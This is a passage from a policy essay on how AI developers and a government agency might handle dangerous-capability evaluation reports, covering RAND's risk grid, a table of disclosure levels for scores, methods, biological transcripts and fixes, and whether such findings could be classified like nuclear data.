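For example, a study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences would fall into the group that researchers publish without hazardous details. Atanda and colleagues warn against applying the grid mechanically. The lowest likelihood score can cover both a 1 percent and a 0.01 percent chance, a difference that matters greatly if the result would be a catastrophe. Many biological transcripts would probably combine a small chance of misuse with very serious consequences, so reviewers would have to rely heavily on judgment.

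RAND's researchers assess a project before it starts, near the beginning, and at the end. An AI developer could do the same, and decide before testing which results it would keep off its ordinary computers. A panel of experts can advise on the hardest cases, but the organization's leaders make the decision. That may suit a research institute, but it would be weaker at a company whose sales depend on the decision, which is another reason to allow an outside appeal.

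### Handling the sample report

Under RAND's four outcomes and the rules above, each part of the sample report would be treated differently. These treatments are inferences, and Atanda and colleagues did not design their framework for AI companies' reports to the government.

| Part | At first | Later | Classification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall scores | Public by broad topic; narrow topics restricted | Public, unless a narrow topic still points to an open weakness | No |
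| Method | Affected developers and a few outside testers | Public in general terms after repairs | Rarely |
| Transcripts | Named experts and officials, on an offline system | Regular review, with no automatic release | Possibly, for the most dangerous government results |
| Planned fixes | The agency and an outside evaluator | Public once complete | No |

The developer could publish the scores when it releases the model. Anthropic suggests a useful test for public risk reports: readers should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the information. If the scores alone would mislead readers, the developer should add an explanation. It should also note where it has removed something and why. An outside evaluator who has read the full report could then say publicly whether the removals were justified, as Anthropic also proposes. The draft Great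 American AI Act would also give licensed auditors access to unredacted material, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

The agency would send the method behind a finding to other developers at once so that they could test their own models. Once they had made repairs, the original developer could publish a general account of what went wrong. The account would leave out working details while copies people had already downloaded remained vulnerable, which might be indefinitely.

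If the developer misses a deadline, publishing the list of planned fixes would reveal an open weakness. The agency could instead announce that the developer missed a safety deadline, without describing the repair.

A small group of biologists would read the transcripts and write separate warnings for DNA companies and vaccine makers. Many transcripts would turn out to be less dangerous than they looked, and the agency could relax the restrictions on them. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a RAND report's lead author said in August that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds for biological weapons. If that is still true, very few transcripts should need stricter handling than this.

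Classification might be justified for a transcript that gave an attacker major new help, or for a government analysis that compared such a transcript with secret intelligence. But the government normally could not classify the developer's own transcripts unless Congress decided to treat dangerous biological findings like nuclear weapons data, which the law restricts no matter who produces it.

The nuclear rules also show the danger of going that far. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who gets an AI model to produce nuclear secrets might face criminal penalties for receiving or mishandling them, though courts have not settled how the law applies. Under a similar rule for biology, a tester could break the law by finding the problem the developer hired her to look for, and the engineers who need to fix the model might not be allowed to read her report.
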